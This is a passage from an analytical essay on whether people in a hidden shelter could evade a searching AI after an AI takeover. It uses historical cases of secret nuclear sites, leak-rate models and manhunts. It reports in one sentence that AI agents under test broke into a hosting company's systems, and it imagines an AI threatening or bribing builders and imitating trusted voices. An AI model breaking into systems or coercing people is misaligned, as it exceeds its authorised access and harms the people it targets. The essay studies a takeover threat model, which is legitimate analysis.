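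Nuclear inspectors have faced a real version of this problem. Since the 2000s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not secretly build nuclear weapons, has studied trade for signs of hidden programmes, partly in response to smuggling networks. Customs records are hard to use for this because the six-digit codes that almost every country uses to sort goods exist mainly for setting tariffs and counting trade. One code covers vacuum pumps of every kind, so a pump for enriching uranium has the same code as a pump for packing cheese. Analysts have to rely on the price, the weight and what else the buyer ordered.

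Illicit shipments are also so rare that, as with the satellite tiles, most alarms from even a good test would be false. A shelter's pumps would be even harder to pick out because, unlike enrichment equipment, they are legal and the seller has no reason to be suspicious.

Proposals for finding hidden AI chips show which methods specialists expect to work better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply-chain tracking with power monitoring, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. It would ban keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as one of several "less robust" extras and gives whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence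 agencies a larger role.

But AI chips are unusually easy to track because their supply chain is so concentrated, whereas concrete, rice and water pumps have many suppliers. The nearest equivalent in a shelter is specialised equipment such as blast doors and filters for poisoned air, since comparatively few firms make it and each has a list of its customers. Such a list could work like the shared ledger in the earlier example of fifty shelters, even if the fifty groups of builders had never heard of one another.

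### Which records can an AI read?

For a shelter built in a rich country in 2024, almost every record in the table would have been created on a computer. Those records might not be difficult for an AI to get. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI that controlled governments and banks would not need to break into their systems.

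Older shelters have fewer digital records, and much of the world's land has never had a formal title. Tax law commonly requires companies to keep their accounts for five to ten years, and many throw them away after that. A contractor's file from 1980, if it still exists, is probably on paper. A desk searcher can't read paper files unless someone has scanned them, but a field searcher could send a robot to read them.

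Paper records give only partial protection, however, because archives and companies have been scanning old documents for decades. The people who arranged the original secrecy had no control over the scanning and no reason to worry that a machine could read everything.

### What the Greenbrier's builders knew

The bunker under the Greenbrier hotel is the best-documented case of a large shelter built in secret by ordinary contractors. Work began in 1959 and took two and a half years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Part of the bunker served openly as the exhibition hall of the hotel's new West Virginia Wing. KUNC's *The Secret Bunker Congress Never Used* (2011) describes how doctors' associations and car companies held meetings there.

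Congressional leaders said afterwards that very few people in Congress or the government had known of the programme. But the builders had a good idea of what they were working on. Futility Closet's *Just in Case* (2019) recounts that Randy Wickline, who hauled the concrete, concluded that "they wasn't building it to keep the rain off of them" after seeing walls two feet thick and a concrete roof that went under 20 feet of soil.

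Suppliers also had information that could expose the bunker. A photograph from around 1960, reproduced by Brookings, shows workers at the Mosler Safe Company standing beside one of the bunker's two vehicle doors, which is half a metre thick and weighs more than 20 tons. A hotel has no use for such a door, so anyone who found both the photograph and the delivery address could have worked out that the bunker was there.

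The cover also had to last for decades after the builders left. Forsythe Associates, the firm whose employees posed as television repairmen, did repair the hotel's televisions. A tour guide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) that this was about 20 per cent of the firm's work and the bunker was the rest. Robert Conte, the hotel's historian, noticed that the wing had many toilets, mostly for men, but he seems to have thought this was only a curiosity.

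In 1992 the journalist Ted Gup asked for a room in the West Virginia Wing, supposedly to write a travel story. Guests never asked for that wing, so the hotel looked into his background and learned that he had already written about a presidential bunker in Virginia, according to Deseret News' *Hotel Executive Tried to Stop Story but Government Wouldn't Help*. The hotel's president wanted to talk him out of publishing, but the government wouldn't support him. Congressional leaders instead asked the Washington Post's editors several times not to reveal the location, according to Deseret News' *U.S. Maintains Secret Bunker for Top Officials*. The Post published the story anyway. The government closed the bunker three years later, according to Time's *A Brief History of the Greenbrier Resort*. Gup's sources included John Londis, the retired first manager of the fake repair firm at the hotel.

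Gup had to find, one at a time, the people who each knew part of the secret. An AI could have compared the safe-maker's order book with the haulier's invoices in a second, if someone had digitised them.

### How quickly do secrets leak?

Someone who plans a shelter would like to know how long a few hundred people can keep quiet. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offered a formula. He wanted to show that very large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come apart long ago, but the same calculation applies to any secret:

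L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the probability that the secret gets out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The formula assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret and that people leak independently.

To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the PRISM programme for spying on internet users (30,000 staff, exposed after six years); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated (6,700 staff, 25 years); and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 staff, six years). He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The first two cases give a p of about 4 in a million, and the FBI case gives about 245 in a million.

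Suppose 500 people know about the shelter, counting occupants, builders and main suppliers. The chance of exposure over thirty years is 6 per cent at the lowest rate, 46 per cent at ten times that rate and 97 per cent at the FBI's rate. So the formula is not much use unless we know which rate applies, and we can't determine that from the three cases.

The Greenbrier bunker offers another rough estimate of p, the chance that any one person who knows the secret exposes it in a given year. If 1,000 people knew or had guessed (an invented number), and the secret had a 50 per cent chance of lasting the 33 years from 1959 to 1992, p was about 21 in a million. At that rate, a secret known to 500 people would have a 27 per cent chance of being exposed within thirty years.

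Readers found a mathematical error within days. Grimes had also applied his formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and the chance of exposure it gave for them fell over time. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the equations. The results for groups of constant size, including the figures above, did not change.

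*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) raised more basic objections. Grimes's rates would be too high because he could only study secrets that had come out, and nobody knows how many have not. But he also deliberately gave the conspirators the benefit of the doubt by counting an agency's entire staff as knowing the secret, which makes the rates too low. This matters a great deal for the shelter, because the 500 people in the example really do know. If only 300 of the 30,000 staff had known the full extent of PRISM, the true rate would be 100 times higher, and the shelter's exposure within thirty years would be almost certain.

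Hagen also disputed the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Edward Snowden exposed the American government's internet spying in 2013, an AT&T technician and two employees of the National Security Agency had already revealed parts of it, with little effect. Snowden succeeded because he had documents to prove his claims. In the Tuskegee case, a group of black professionals sent two major newspapers an editorial denouncing the study, and nothing happened. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the study in 1972, had tried several times before.

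Many secrets also never reach a newspaper. People tell a husband, a sister or a friend, who tells no one else. Hagen uses this to argue that "someone would have talked" is a weak reason for rejecting a conspiracy theory, since someone may well have talked without the public hearing about it.

### A searcher that reads private messages

Hagen's argument is much less reassuring if the people inside are hiding from an AI rather than from newspapers. Many of the leaks he describes never became public because nobody believed or published them, or because the leaker told only a sister. An AI with access to private messages doesn't need a leak to become public, and it can send a drone to check a doubtful one. Grimes's p therefore understates the risk here, because it measures how often secrets reach the public, and people must mention them much more often than that.

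If each of the 500 people has a 1 per cent chance of ever mentioning the shelter in a message that survives, the chance that none of them does is 0.7 per cent. The mention could be indirect. A driver's message about spending all week taking concrete up a remote track would be enough to give the shelter away if his phone's location for that week also survived.

Encryption helps hide messages about a shelter, unless the searcher gets hold of either phone or a backup. A machine that flagged every mention of bunkers would find too many to check, because golfers, gamers and people who only daydream about building one mention them too. But the searcher can ignore any message that does not fit with a plot of land, a purchase or an unexplained patch of bare ground in an old satellite picture, which should leave far fewer.

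An AI could also question the people who built the shelter. Baker and colleagues consider interviews a relatively simple way to catch governments breaking an AI agreement, because liars may contradict one another, but they say it is unclear how well interviews work. They think the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. If any of the builders survived the takeover outside the shelter, an AI could threaten them or offer them food, and they might soon betray a client they worked for five years earlier.

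Once the door is closed, the 100 people inside can still turn down the pumps, repair a vent or stay off the radio, but they can't delete an invoice from a supplier's backup or a text message from a stranger's phone. They also can't find out whether such records exist.

An AI could read every record within its reach in the first months after a takeover, so the risk from records would be highest early on, unlike the steady yearly discovery risk assumed earlier. If those records reveal the shelter's location, the shelter may not last a year. If they don't, old records become much less of a threat, although the AI may still decrypt an archive or search paper files later. A cellar that one family dug by hand in 1975 might have left almost no records, but it would not hold 100 people and ten years of food.

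## How were secret nuclear facilities found?

Several governments have built nuclear facilities in secret while foreign intelligence agencies looked for them. Like the builders of a hidden shelter, these governments had to do conspicuous work without revealing its purpose, buy unusual equipment and trust the people they hired.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Of the four facilities in the table, Al Kibar was a reactor and the other three were for enrichment.

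| Facility | Work began | First known suspicion | Confirmation | Time hidden | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Iraq | Early 1980s | 1979, by one physicist's account | July 1991 | About 10 years | Inspectors on the ground |
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | 2002 or earlier | February 2003 | About 2 years | An opposition group's tip, then a visit |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2001 to 2005, in stages | Spring 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |
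| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | Some years before 2009 | September 2009 | 3 years or more | Secret intelligence and Iran's own letter |

Governments have not published everything they knew, so some suspicions may be older than the table shows.

### The machines nobody expected

Iraq spent much of the 1980s trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more tightly, so a collector can catch them separately. Davis and Kay estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole weapons effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. By 1991, Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

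American analysts suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, they discounted the possibility that Iraq was using calutrons because the United States had found them slow and inefficient when it used them for its first bombs in the 1940s. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, which it was also trying to build. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed the programme too, although some of the secret work went on at a site they regularly visited.

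At least one outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, says he discovered Iraq's interest in calutrons in 1979. On the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he disputes the official view that nobody knew of it before the Gulf War, but he did not write his report until 1995.

Iraq's defeat in 1991 opened the country to inspectors. The IAEA says the first team left Vienna for Baghdad on 14 May. In June, satellite images led inspectors to an army barracks, where Iraqi officials obstructed them. Laboratory tests on samples from Iraqi sites helped disprove the government's cover stories. On 7 July the foreign minister wrote to the United Nations describing Iraq's "peaceful nuclear programme", according to the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation. He admitted to the calutrons but not to the plan for a weapon.

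Satellites showed inspectors where to go, and the inspectors' visits and samples provided most of the remaining evidence. An AI looking for shelters might also start with a wrong idea of what people would build. But the mistake about Iraq lasted ten years partly because nobody could enter and check the right buildings, whereas someone searching for shelters on the ground could.

### A plain building in the desert

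The search for Syria's reactor is easier to follow because American officials explained it to journalists step by step in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Their account starts with contacts between people, not with images. In 2001, American agencies learned that North Korean nuclear specialists were dealing with senior Syrians. After reviewing older intelligence, they concluded that the dealings had probably started by 1997. By 2003 they thought the two countries were probably cooperating on something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where.

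In 2005 intelligence analysts heard about a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. They then searched satellite images of the region and found a large, unexplained building in a canyon near the Euphrates.

The images did not reveal the building's purpose. Syria had covered the reactor hall with thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The analysts could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system. The only sharp pictures in the archives showed the building after its outside was complete.

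In spring 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of handheld photographs of the inside and outside of the building at different stages of construction. Some showed the top of the reactor and its pattern of vertical tubes. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite images, which established that the photographs showed the same building. The officials wouldn't say who had obtained them. Journalists later reported that Israeli agents had copied them from a Syrian official's computer.

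Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007. Syria then tore down what was left, partly at night and under tarpaulins, but the demolition exposed the thick concrete around the reactor and confirmed what the photographs had shown.

An AI could have sped up the middle of this search. At the speed of the program that looked for fracking wells in Pennsylvania, it could have searched all of Dayr az Zawr, about 33,000 square kilometres, in little more than half an hour. Like the human analysts, it would have ended up with a picture of a plain, box-shaped building in the desert. It would have saved more time by analysing the photographs on the official's computer as soon as they were stored there.

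Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied that the building was a reactor. The Washington Times (2008) reported that he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site in the open desert, in view of satellites, without anti-aircraft guns. Leaving out the guns may have helped to hide the building, since they would have marked it as important, and searchers who expected a secret site to be guarded might overlook one that wasn't.

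### Two plants in Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group thought the site would make reactor fuel. Analysts outside government then bought satellite pictures and worked out that it was probably an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

*Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (Habib, 2007) uses Natanz to show the limits of satellite images. Images with one-metre resolution can reveal the production areas of a known enrichment plant, as they do at Kahuta in Pakistan, but a searcher needs other information to know roughly where to look. At Natanz, that information came from the opposition group. Some specialists suspect that Western agencies already knew about the site and were keeping it secret when the group revealed it.

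Fordow was better protected because Iran built it inside a mountain, near Qom. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's location. American officials said they had been watching it for years and that Iran had disclosed the plant only because it realised they knew. The officials have never fully explained how they identified it.

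Iran said it had started the plant in 2007, but the IAEA found in archived satellite images that construction had taken place at the site between 2002 and 2004 and had resumed in 2006. Once someone knew which mountain to look at, they could use the images to correct Iran's dates. Analysts could have seen the same images for years before that, but they didn't know where to look, and tunnels in a mountain could have had many other uses.

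### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

All four of these suspicions proved right. In 1998 American intelligence officials suspected that North Korea was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri, in breach of an agreement to freeze its nuclear programme. Satellite pictures showed extensive digging.

Quinones wrote *North Korea's Underground Construction* before anyone had inspected the site, and argued that the United States should do so before deciding what it was. He had been the State Department's North Korea desk officer, and had travelled widely in the country and seen many kinds of underground facility. This is the base-rate problem again, because a new tunnel is weak evidence of a reactor in a country that has many tunnels for other purposes.

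Negotiating access to the site took months. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let inspectors see it. It eventually dropped the fee, and after the inspection it received 600,000 tons of food worth about $300 million. The Arms Control Association notes that the American government insisted its food aid was purely humanitarian, though it also agreed to help North Korea grow potatoes.

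In May 1999, 14 Americans spent three days at the site and found a large, empty tunnel complex. FAS reports that excavation was almost complete but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team visited a year later and found nothing new.

The visit showed that the tunnels held no reactor, but not what North Korea had meant to put in them or might put there later. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999), the State Department's spokesman said that construction had not reached the stage at which nuclear equipment would have arrived.

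The United States took most of a year to check one false alarm. An AI that controlled the area would not need to negotiate access and could send a machine the same day. It could also leave a sensor at the entrance in case anyone moved in later.

### Weapons that were not there

Both the worst false alarm and the longest miss were in Iraq. After inspectors left the country in 1998, outside experts began to worry about what was happening there. One reason, according to Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002), was that Iraq had never handed over two complete bomb designs, whose existence high-ranking defectors revealed only after the inspectors had left.

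In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of their case rested on orders for thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets. Another clue, a set of papers about buying uranium from Niger, was forged. Inspectors returned in November and found no sign of a revived programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

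The specialists were right about the tubes. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

Purchase records and informants had helped searchers elsewhere, but in Iraq they misled analysts. The analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding something, partly because it had fooled them before 1991, so they treated each ambiguous clue as support for the others. An AI that combined invoices, messages and land records could make the same error if an earlier conclusion that it had found a shelter influenced how it interpreted each new record.

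Even an AI that could have every suspected site visited might find it hard to conclude that nothing was left to find. The Iraq Survey Group had more than a thousand people, control of the country and the programme's former leaders to question, and it took about a year and a half to report its conclusions.

### What leaks from a nuclear plant

These searches depended heavily on informants because instruments could not reliably detect nuclear work from far away. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reviewed the detection methods and found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system. He put this down to cost, limited detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. He thought research could improve the prospects for detection, but he expected the long-term verification of nuclear agreements to depend on other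 methods because countermeasures are possible.

A working reactor is the easiest secret nuclear facility to find. One the size of Al Kibar would produce roughly 20 megawatts of heat, a thousand times as much as the imaginary shelter. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp says that infrared satellites can look for waste heat leaving buildings or entering rivers and seas. Reactors also leak small amounts of radioactive gases such as xenon. Neither heat nor gas could have revealed Al Kibar, because Israel destroyed it before it started running.

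Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel releases another radioactive gas, krypton-85. But more than seventy years of this work around the world has left so much krypton-85 in the air that a small secret plant is hard to detect at a distance, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Reactors also give off neutrinos, particles that pass through any amount of rock or shielding. But they pass through detectors just as easily, so neutrino detectors are so far practical only for monitoring a known reactor from nearby.

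Enrichment leaves fewer traces. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas, and most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak usually draws air in rather than letting gas out. Kemp (2008) wrote in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* that no publicly known method could detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

Kemp suggested looking instead for the plant that makes the gas, where the pipes are above atmospheric pressure and so leak outwards. In damp air the gas forms a fine dust that is chemically unlike natural uranium. Kemp used the record of one American plant of the 1960s to estimate that a secret plant supplying enough gas for one bomb a year would leak about ten grams a day. His weather model suggested that this dust would make up about one part in a billion of the solid particles in city air 200 to 300 kilometres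 downwind.

Several laboratory methods can detect traces that small, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for this dust. His estimate also relies on leaks from a single old plant and assumes that no legal plant nearby produces the same dust. Ten years later he was still proposing that the detectors be developed, as small solar-powered boxes that governments could place around a country like weather stations.

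Nothing that comes out of a shelter's vent is as distinctive as this dust.

### The closest match to a quiet shelter

Early uranium enrichment plants were conspicuous. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a blog post, quotes Kemp on the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enclosed 44 acres under one roof. In 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few dozen technicians and a handful of engineers could build a centrifuge plant small enough to fit in a school cafeteria and able to make enough material for one bomb a year.

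Habib gives similar figures for a hall of 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani design. The table compares such a hall with the imaginary shelter.

| | Centrifuge hall, one bomb a year | Shelter for 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 500 m² | About 950 m² |
| Electricity | About 200 kW | About 10 kW |
| Cost | As little as $20 million in 2014 | Over $10 million |
| Deliveries while in use | Uranium gas | None until the stores run out |
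| What escapes | Heat, and almost no gas | Heat, and 100 kg of carbon dioxide a day |

Both could fit inside an ordinary building or a modest tunnel, and neither needs a tall chimney or a river for cooling. Kemp adds that a centrifuge hall's heat pattern doesn't distinguish it from other industrial buildings. Its motors give off a magnetic signal, but Habib calculated that a sensor would have to be within one or two kilometres to pick up 1,000 unshielded centrifuges. Metal casings could reduce that range to a few hundred metres or less.

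The shelter uses a twentieth of the hall's power and does not need a second secret plant to supply its occupants. But the hall's staff can go home at night, and the hall can be in an industrial estate, where a ventilation fan does not attract attention.

Decision Sciences' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons* describes a large centrifuge facility in North Korea that remained hidden until 2010, when the government gave a Stanford University professor a tour. The North Koreans had installed it in an existing building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site and one of the places that satellite analysts watched most closely. American agencies had long suspected North Korea of trying to enrich uranium, but they apparently did not know that it was doing so there.

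Years of close overhead surveillance may not be enough to identify a secret nuclear facility in an ordinary-looking building, at least in a place like Yongbyon, where trucks and workers are a normal sight.

### Iran's uranium since 2025

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its working enrichment plants, including Fordow. Fordow was hard to destroy because it was built inside a mountain, but once Iran's enemies knew where it was, they could keep planning until they had a weapon that could reach it.

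The uranium was harder to track. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By November, according to a confidential report described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025), the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium, meaning it could no longer connect its last count with what was there now.

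Inspectors had a good guess about where much of Iran's uranium stockpile was. In March 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that a little over 200 kilograms had been in a tunnel complex at Isfahan at the last inspection and was probably still there. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the complex was the only target that seemed to have escaped serious damage. Grossi reasoned that the uranium was still there because observers using satellites and other means had seen no movement suggesting that Iran had removed it. Shortly before the war, the agency had tracked a convoy carrying what it thought was a substantial amount of uranium out of Fordow.

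That is weaker than counting the containers. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the 440.9 kilograms would take up about 130 litres, roughly a bathful, though safe storage needs more room. A few vans could move it. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, says that satellite images have shown vehicles moving near the tunnels, but such images do not show what the vehicles are carrying.

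Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels.

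The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) notes that inspectors visited Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day before the war. Without that access, they have had to work remotely. They know about the plant from Iran's own declaration, and they have satellite pictures of the complex where it probably is, but they can't connect the two with certainty. The same uncertainty might help people in a shelter deep inside a known tunnel system for as long as the AI had no machines to send in, since the AI, unlike the IAEA, would not need permission to enter.

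### How far the comparison holds

The governments in these cases had guards, and they could refuse inspectors, charge for a visit or demolish a site before anyone arrived. People in a shelter after a takeover would have none of these protections, so they would have very little time once a searcher suspected their location.

The governments also exposed themselves in ways that shelter builders could avoid. Syria depended on North Korean experts, whom American agencies were already watching, and contacts between the two countries were the first clue to Al Kibar. American officials also knew that North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002. Shelter builders can use only local suppliers and buy mostly ordinary goods.

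A secret is also more likely to come out when more people share it. Iraq employed about 27,000 people, compared with the 500 who know about the shelter in the earlier example. At the lowest leak rate that Grimes estimated, a secret shared by 27,000 people would have a 64 per cent chance of coming out within ten years, and one shared by 500 would have a 2 per cent chance. The true chance for Iraq is surely lower, since many of the workers need not have known what they were building.

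Perhaps the largest difference is that these governments had enemies looking for their facilities at the time. Israel saw a Syrian reactor as a threat to its existence and was willing to spend years and risk agents' lives to learn about one building. Nobody is making a comparable effort to find private shelters today. An AI that took over later could not go back to the time of construction to recruit a builder or photograph a half-finished room.

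The occupants therefore benefit from having no enemy while the shelter is being built, when it is most exposed. The benefit is smaller in a country where builders photograph their work with their phones, because the AI may find photographs like those of Al Kibar in an ordinary backup.

### The plants missing from the table

The four facilities in the table stayed hidden for about 21 years in total before searchers found them. If the risk of discovery was the same every year, four discoveries in 21 years works out to a risk of 19 per cent a year. A shelter facing that risk would have a 0.2 per cent chance of staying hidden for thirty years.

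But the table includes only facilities that somebody found. Suppose four others have each stayed hidden for 20 years. That would make four discoveries in a combined 101 years, a yearly risk of about 4 per cent, and the shelter's chance of lasting thirty years would rise to 30 per cent. Nobody knows how many undiscovered facilities there really are, so the four here are only an illustration. The estimated yearly risk would also fall if North Korea's hall at Yongbyon were not counted as a discovery, since the government revealed it.

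Syria may also have had a second secret plant that was never found. The Al Kibar reactor would have made plutonium inside its fuel rods, and Syria would have needed another plant to extract it. The American officials agreed that the reactor made no sense without one, but they said there was none in the area. This was one reason they had only low confidence that the reactor was for weapons. Syria may never have started building an extraction plant, or it may have put one somewhere that nobody looked.

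## How long have hunted people stayed hidden?

People in hiding need food every day, and often someone to bring it, whereas a centrifuge hall can stand empty for months. The table compares three men hunted by armies and intelligence agencies with four cases in which people searched much less or not at all.

| Who | Time hidden | Group | Supplies | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 8 months | One man and two helpers | Helpers brought them | A captured associate gave away the farm |
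| Osama bin Laden, Pakistan | Over 5 years in one house, 9 in all | More than 20 people | Two brothers did the shopping | The CIA followed his courier |
| Yahya Sinwar, Gaza | 1 year | One man and a few guards | Stocked tunnels | A patrol ran into him |
| Hiroo Onoda, Philippines | 29 years | Four men, later one | Stolen rice and cattle, wild fruit | A traveller met him, and his old commander ordered him to stop |
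| Shoichi Yokoi, Guam | 27 years | A small group, later one man | Wild food and river shrimp | Two local men met him at a river |
| Lykov family, Siberia | 42 years | Up to six | A garden, and some contact with locals | Geologists saw the garden from the air |
| Christopher Knight, Maine | 27 years | One man | About 40 burglaries a year | An alarm went off during a burglary |

The hunted men stayed hidden for months or years, and the others for decades. Searchers put more effort into finding the hunted men, but bin Laden and Sinwar also kept giving orders, so somebody had to carry messages to and from them. The Lykovs had nobody to write to, and the 100 people in the shelter would be more like them in this respect.

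### Saddam's farm

American troops took Baghdad on 9 April 2003. The United States offered $25 million for Saddam Hussein and spent months questioning captured senior officials, most of whom did not know where he was. Interrogators made more progress when they turned to the bodyguards, drivers and cousins from a few families around Tikrit, his home region, and worked out who was still helping whom.

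On 12 December the Americans caught one of these men in Baghdad, and within a day he had told them about a farm at Ad-Dawr, near Tikrit. About 600 soldiers went there the next evening. They searched two farmhouses and found nobody, then found Saddam nearby in a hole just big enough to lie down in, with an air pipe and a lid under bricks and dirt. The hole was presumably hidden well enough that a passing patrol would miss it, but it delayed the soldiers by less than an hour once they knew which farm to search.

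### How a courier led to bin Laden

Bin Laden escaped from American and Afghan forces in the mountains of Tora Bora in December 2001. Over the next few years, prisoners told the CIA about a courier they called Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. This was a nickname, so the agency could not look it up in phone company records. In January 2004 Kurdish forces captured Hassan Ghul, another al-Qaeda courier, who said that al-Kuwaiti was close to bin Laden. Two senior prisoners played al-Kuwaiti down or claimed not to know him, which analysts took as a sign that they were protecting someone important.

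The CIA didn't learn the real name of Osama bin Laden's courier, Ibrahim Saeed Ahmed, until about 2007. In 2010 American eavesdroppers picked up one of his phone calls, and that summer agents spotted his car in Peshawar. They followed it to a large house in Abbottabad, less than a mile from Pakistan's main military academy.

The house was much bigger than its neighbours and had walls up to 5.5 metres high. Ahmed and his brother had no obvious source of income. The residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection, and the house had no telephone line or internet connection. The missing phone line was a clue, like the blank squares on the Chinese map. It would have meant nothing in a poor village, but in an expensive house in a garrison town it suggested that someone inside was afraid of being overheard.

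Overhead cameras showed a tall man who walked around the garden every day and never left, but they did not show his face. A doctor working for the CIA ran a vaccination campaign in the town to obtain DNA from the children in the house, but failed to get it. By spring 2011 the officials advising President Obama, who had all seen the same evidence, gave probabilities from about 40 to 95 per cent that the man was bin Laden. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 per cent and told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger. Morell thought that analysts who had lived through that mistake gave lower figures than those who had spent the years since successfully tracking terrorists.

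Analysts disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was in the house until American commandos entered it on 2 May 2011 and killed him. The disagreement mattered because a raid in Pakistan, a friendly country, was a serious step. A searcher in the field could instead check by flying a small drone through a window.

Bin Laden had not used a phone for years, which probably explains why he stayed hidden for so long. But more than 20 people lived in the house. Someone had to buy their food, see to repairs and carry bin Laden's letters, and the CIA found the man who did.

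### People hardly anyone was looking for

Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went on fighting on the small Philippine island of Lubang for nearly 29 years after Japan's surrender. Of the three soldiers who began with him, one surrendered in 1950 and the others died in shootings in 1954 and 1972. Search parties left leaflets and letters from relatives, which Onoda thought were tricks. Islanders often saw him because he stole their rice and killed their cattle. He also killed some of the islanders. Everyone on Lubang knew that somebody was hiding in the hills, but for decades nobody could find out where.

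In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a Japanese traveller, went looking for Onoda alone and met him within days. Suzuki camped where Onoda would notice him, and Onoda came to see who he was. Onoda refused to leave until his former commander, by then a bookseller, flew in and read him an order to stop fighting. An AI that could imitate a trusted voice might be used in a similar way, and this would take far less effort than searching every hillside.

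Guam is one and a half times the size of Gaza and had large American bases the whole time Japanese soldiers were hiding there. Masashi Ito came out of hiding in 1960, after woodsmen had captured his last companion. Yokoi lived in a hole he had dug and stayed hidden until January 1972, when two local men found him at a river where he had gone to check his traps.

The Lykovs belonged to the Old Believers, a religious group that the Soviet authorities persecuted, and fled into the Siberian forest in 1936. In 1978 geologists looking for somewhere to land a helicopter saw the garden beside the family's hut on a remote mountainside. The family was less isolated than the famous version of the story suggests. Agafia Lykova, the last survivor, said in 2019 that local people had been in touch with them over the years, and a newspaper had written about them in the 1950s. They stayed hidden mainly because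 the people who knew about them did not much care. They lived without supplies, and Agafia's mother starved to death after a frost killed their crops in 1961.

Knight walked into the woods of Maine in 1986, aged 20, and lived in a tent among boulders within a mile of summer cabins. He committed about 1,000 burglaries for food, gas, batteries and books. The owners knew someone was robbing them, and some set up cameras. In 2013 a game warden who had not found the tent put a motion sensor in the kitchen of a holiday camp that Knight had robbed many times, and caught him as he came out.

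One capture in 1,000 burglaries suggests a risk of about 0.1 per cent each time, or 4 per cent a year at Knight's rate. This estimate is shaky because it comes from a single case, but it shows why the shelter needs its 220 tonnes of stored food. If 100 people each foraged as often as Knight did, they would make 4,000 trips a year. At the same risk per trip, at least one of them would almost certainly be caught within a year.

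### Hostages in Gaza

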